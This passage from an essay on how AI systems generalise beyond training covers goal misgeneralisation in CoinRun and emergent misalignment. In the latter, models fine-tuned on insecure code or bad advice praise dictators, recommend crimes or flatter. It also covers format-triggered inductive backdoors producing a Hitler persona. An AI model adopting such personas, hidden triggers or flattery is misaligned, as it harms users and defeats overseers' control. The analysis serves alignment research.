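One reply is that narrow training produces narrow abilities. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, a transformer trained on a few tasks memorised them, while one trained on many learned a method that worked on new tasks. A model trained only in an artificial environment may be more like the first transformer, and a model trained on much of the web more like the second. This is a fair objection to applying results from artificial environments directly to large models. But researchers can't easily get the missing evidence from large models, because the training data are so broad that it is hard to find questions that are certainly new.

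Failures on longer inputs and new formats are also ambiguous. Transformers trained on short strings fail on longer ones for some tasks but not others, depending on whether a suitable short program exists, so a failure at a new length may reflect the particular task. The fine-tuned models that failed at Sokoban when the moves were renamed could still solve the puzzles but gave the moves their old names, so a wrong answer to a reworded question does not always mean that the model's reasoning failed.

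The word "mirage" also combines two claims. The first, Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis, is that training data shape the reasoning and limit where it works. This is plausible and compatible with most of the explanations for OOD success. The second is that the reasoning is not real, which does not follow from the first. The small transformer that learned to add using angles got its method entirely from training examples, yet it still computed the sums. Whether a chain of thought computes anything depends on what its steps do, not on where the model learned them.

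### Proofs that nobody had written

Open mathematical problems provide a test that doesn't require removing any training examples. If no one has proved a conjecture, its proof can't be in the training data, so an AI system that proves it can't have copied the proof.

A proof of this kind also counts against the broad version of the mirage claim, which says that step-by-step reasoning breaks down whenever the answer is new. Most of the proof's individual steps may still be familiar, much as a Category 5 storm might be familiar even in an unfamiliar ocean. Mathematicians have written down an enormous number of definitions, lemmas and techniques, and a new proof may combine old ones in an order nobody had tried.

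Recombination on this scale is hard. If a proof takes 100 steps and each step has ten sensible options, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. To find a proof, the model has to be much more likely to produce good sequences than others. It must have learned this preference from other problems, including through reinforcement learning on chains of steps, because it had no examples of the finished proof.

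Search can then make up for a preference that is far from perfect, as long as success isn't too unlikely on each attempt. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof on each attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one, and a proof-checking program can identify it. But if the chance per attempt were one in 10¹⁰⁰, no practical amount of search would help.

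It is harder to tell how much of a particular proof came from recombining known methods and how much from new ones. To learn more, researchers could adapt the cyclone experiment by removing every text that uses a certain technique from a model's training data, retraining the model, and seeing whether it reinvents the technique when a problem requires it. This would be extremely expensive for a frontier model, and the filter would probably miss some texts because mathematicians describe the same technique in so many ways.

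### Right once and right every time

Proving a theorem shows what a system can do at its best, but not how reliably it answers even easy questions. If a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, that score does not determine how many it would answer correctly every time in five tries.

The answer depends on the kind of errors it makes. If the model always fails the same 3% of questions and always gets the others right, its score stays at 97% however often it has to repeat them. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing any question each time, it gets a given question right five times in a row with probability

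0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

In the second case, if the model tried each question five times, it would fail about one question in seven at least once. Asking each question only once cannot distinguish the two cases.

Testing a model on close variants of a question can reveal more than repeating the question exactly. A model that relies on a particular wording may answer every repeat correctly and still fail when someone rewords the question.

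Unreliability does less harm where someone can check the answers before using them. A mathematician can discard 4,999 failed proofs and keep the one that a checker accepts, but a weather service has to issue its cyclone forecast before anyone can know whether it is right.

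## What unintended generalisation shows about the role of design

A system can behave consistently on unfamiliar inputs without doing what its designers wanted. The designers' wishes cannot explain such behaviour, so these cases are a good test of how much those wishes explain in general.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a network that chooses the character's moves, on 100,000 generated levels. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

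Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't detect it would have, so the coin may have had some influence. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. An agent that kept dying or getting stuck would have lost the skills.

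"Go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in the data distinguished the two goals. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and randomising more levels reduced it further. But an agent can keep pursuing a substitute goal despite some counterexamples. In a maze game, an agent learned to go to the top-right corner because the cheese it had to find was always there. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

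The training objective matters too. Suppose one level in 1,000 has its coin away from the far right. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, which training may never correct, but it can lose all the reward in that one level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest shortfall in any level. In experiments on small grid worlds, methods that try to minimise the largest shortfall were more robust, though they did not always find the best solution.

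It isn't always obvious which behaviour counts as the failure. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely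 disappeared.

This is called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* mentions a survey, taken before publication, in which experts found the result highly unexpected.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment in many domains. Because a reward is a number that carries very little information about how to be malicious, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something the model already represented.

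The fine-tuning may have erased earlier safety training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Some evidence does suggest that erasure plays a part. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, although the most downvoted caused more.

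Measurements of misalignment also need careful interpretation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that such quick recoveries in its own experiments were largely due to differences in answer length.

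### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything, and either would fit the data equally well. In 2025, Turner and colleagues found that the narrow solution needed larger changes to the weights for the same fit. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that the broad solution is easier to reach, using measures of efficiency and stability.

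A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model already has a feature of strength 1 that makes any answer harmful, and one of strength 0.1 that makes only medical answers harmful. To fit the training data, the weights u and v on these features must satisfy

u + 0.1v = 1

The narrow solution is u = 0 and v = 10, with a squared norm of 100. Gradient descent from zero instead reaches a solution that relies almost entirely on the first, stronger feature, as it did with the weakly represented pixel, and has a squared norm of 0.99. A question about cars activates only the first feature, so the output is 0.99, almost as harmful as on medical questions.

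Real models are not linear in this way, but attempts to get the narrow solution by adjusting the training have mostly failed. Zhang and colleagues trained models on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a pattern that would explain this. They compared the rates of unsafe answers in the training domain and in another domain, using the same Φ⁻¹ transformation that puts image classifiers' accuracies on a line. Across five models, the points for each pair of domains again lay close to a line. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along that line, so these settings reduced unsafe answers in other domains mainly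 by weakening the unsafe behaviour learned in the training domain.

In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the last three layers lowered the line's slope by a median of 0.28, so unsafe advice spread less for the same amount learned. Different amounts of weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13. Restricting the layers didn't work for excessive flattery, which spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

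### Old names for birds

The broad change need not be malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it was asked to name a bird species and gave a name used only in the nineteenth century. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century when asked about other things. It called the electrical telegraph a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states.

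Their explanation uses Bayes's rule. If D is the training data and M a way the model might behave, then

P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) · P(M)

A modern assistant would almost never answer only with archaic names, so P(D | M) is tiny for the model's old behaviour. P(D | M) is equally high for "speak from the nineteenth century" and "speak from the nineteenth century only when naming birds", so the choice between these two depends on the prior P(M). Betley and colleagues suggest that the general version has the higher prior because the pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers but nobody who speaks like one only when naming birds.

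This explanation is plausible, but they offer it after the fact and say that a general method of prediction may be hard to find. The effect also varies between models. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found it much weaker in one open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

Models can learn a narrow rule when the data require one. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that each matched a harmless fact about Hitler, such as a taste for Wagner, and it adopted his persona generally. They then gave those answers a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary examples, which made up 97% of the data. The model then adopted the persona only when the format appeared. Like the randomly placed coins, the ordinary examples made the broad rule inconsistent with some of the data.

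### Does a goal or a persona explain the behaviour?

It is natural to say that the CoinRun agent wants to go right, or that the model trained on insecure code has become evil. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts what it does.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts this as an account of what people mean by an agent but denies that it can support predictions about new settings. A description in terms of goals may fit everything a system has done so far without explaining why it fits or why it should keep fitting in new circumstances. Explaining that requires other evidence, such as the system's internal workings, its inductive biases, or the past behaviour of similar systems.

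One could reply by requiring the description to hold in new settings too, but this seems to concede Shah's point, because justifying such a description takes assumptions about the system's architecture and biases.

In CoinRun, "it wants the coin", "it wants to reach the wall" and "it wants to go right" all described the agent perfectly during training. To tell the last two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got there. The network also had a second output, which estimated future reward and helped to train the output that chose the moves. That estimate was highest just before the wall. So one part of the network was tracking the wall while the part that chose the moves took the agent past it, which makes it hard to say what the agent as a whole wanted.

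Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test for goals, which compares how probable a path through the environment is for something pursuing a reward and for something following fixed reactions. In a grid world, the test put the probability of goal pursuit above 99% for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and at about 7% for one that wandered. The test separates the two kinds of failure, but only after someone has observed the path.

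"Evil persona" would also explain nothing if it only summarised the model's answers. Wang and colleagues looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They found a feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in open models to web documents about villains and domination.

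Nadaf extracted a related set of directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout the fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. This is good evidence that the structure existed before the fine-tuning, though only for one 14-billion-parameter model. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not isolate what makes that behaviour generalise.

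In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's representations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less malicious as this distance increased, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as by turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment on average.

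For three of the four datasets, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious answer, so the type of question may explain some of the apparent effect of distance. Still, these results count against the idea that a single mechanism makes a model evil on every question. They are compatible with features that exist before fine-tuning and become active to different degrees on different questions.

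### When nobody minds the surprise

The same kind of spread can be useful. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned to follow instructions only in English could answer requests in other languages, including complex ones, helpfully and in the right language. This required enough fine-tuning data and settings chosen with other languages in mind, and the answers were less factually reliable than those in English.

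People welcome a model's tendency to follow instructions beyond its training examples when the request is for a recipe in Portuguese. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports a conjecture that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, answered questions about how to commit crimes because of goal misgeneralisation. If so, the tendency that counts as an achievement with the recipe was also responsible for this fault.

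Good behaviour can spread from narrow training too. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that had been trained only to be helpful. They used 500 further helpful answers and 500 safe responses to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. The model became safer across a broad benchmark, including in categories they had filtered out of the training data.

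In each of the following cases a broad rule and a narrow one both fit the fine-tuning data, and the broad one largely won.

| Fine-tuning data | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Which people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Do harm | Write insecure code | Neither |
| Archaic bird names | Speak from the nineteenth century | Use old names for birds | Narrow |
| Instructions in English | Follow instructions | Follow instructions in English | Broad |
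| Safe replies about harassment | Avoid helping with harm | Avoid helping with harassment | Broad |

In weak-to-strong generalisation, too, a system does better than its training examples. In 2023 Burns and colleagues studied strong "student" models trained on labels from weaker "teacher" models, and such a student can outperform its teacher. Suppose the teacher gets 10% of the labels wrong. A student that fits every label copies those mistakes, but one that settles on a simpler rule it already represents well may disagree with the teacher on exactly the examples the teacher mislabelled.

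Later theory supports this picture but also shows its limits. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple teacher and a more flexible student. With plenty of data, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long could undo this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its own model of the problem, brief training on a weak teacher's labels does not converge on the right function however much data there is, because the teacher's errors are systematic and more examples repeat them.

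The same mechanisms probably produce both welcome and unwelcome generalisation. The calculation with u and v is the same whether or not the strong feature is harmful. If the feature made answers safe instead, training on one category of request would make the model safer everywhere, much as Del Pinal and colleagues observed. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody seems to have traced both kinds of generalisation through the same model. Li and colleagues also found that even two harmful datasets could change a model along unrelated internal directions.

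### What the designers still explain

If systems generalise coherently in ways nobody wanted, then coherent behaviour on unfamiliar inputs does not require anyone to have intended it. This inference seems sound, even though people did intend much of what the CoinRun agent did. They wanted it to learn to handle obstacles, and they acted on this by varying the levels. They also wanted it to collect the coin, but this did not change where they placed the coin.

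*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that nobody designed learning algorithms to have the implicit bias that makes them generalise well.

Defenders of design can reply that wanted generalisation is far more common than unwanted in the systems people use, and that intentions help to explain this. Suppose 40 of 100 fine-tuned models generalise as their makers hope, and tests catch 90% of the rest. Of the 46 models that pass, 40 (87%) generalise as hoped. The makers' intentions explain the rise from 40% to 87%, but not the initial 40%.

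Designers can also improve a model's initial behaviour by changing its pretraining data, but this may not affect how the model generalises from later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models pretrained on different data, one of which was given extra text about well-behaved AI. That model misbehaved less at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad financial, medical or sports advice.

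Published failures are a poor guide to how often unintended generalisation happens, because researchers often set them up on purpose. Langosco and colleagues, for example, kept the coin at the end of every training level to see what the agent would learn. Emergent misalignment is more worrying because it came as a surprise. Before 2025, few people would have checked a coding model's opinion of dictators, and the 40% figure is the one that matters for questions nobody checks.
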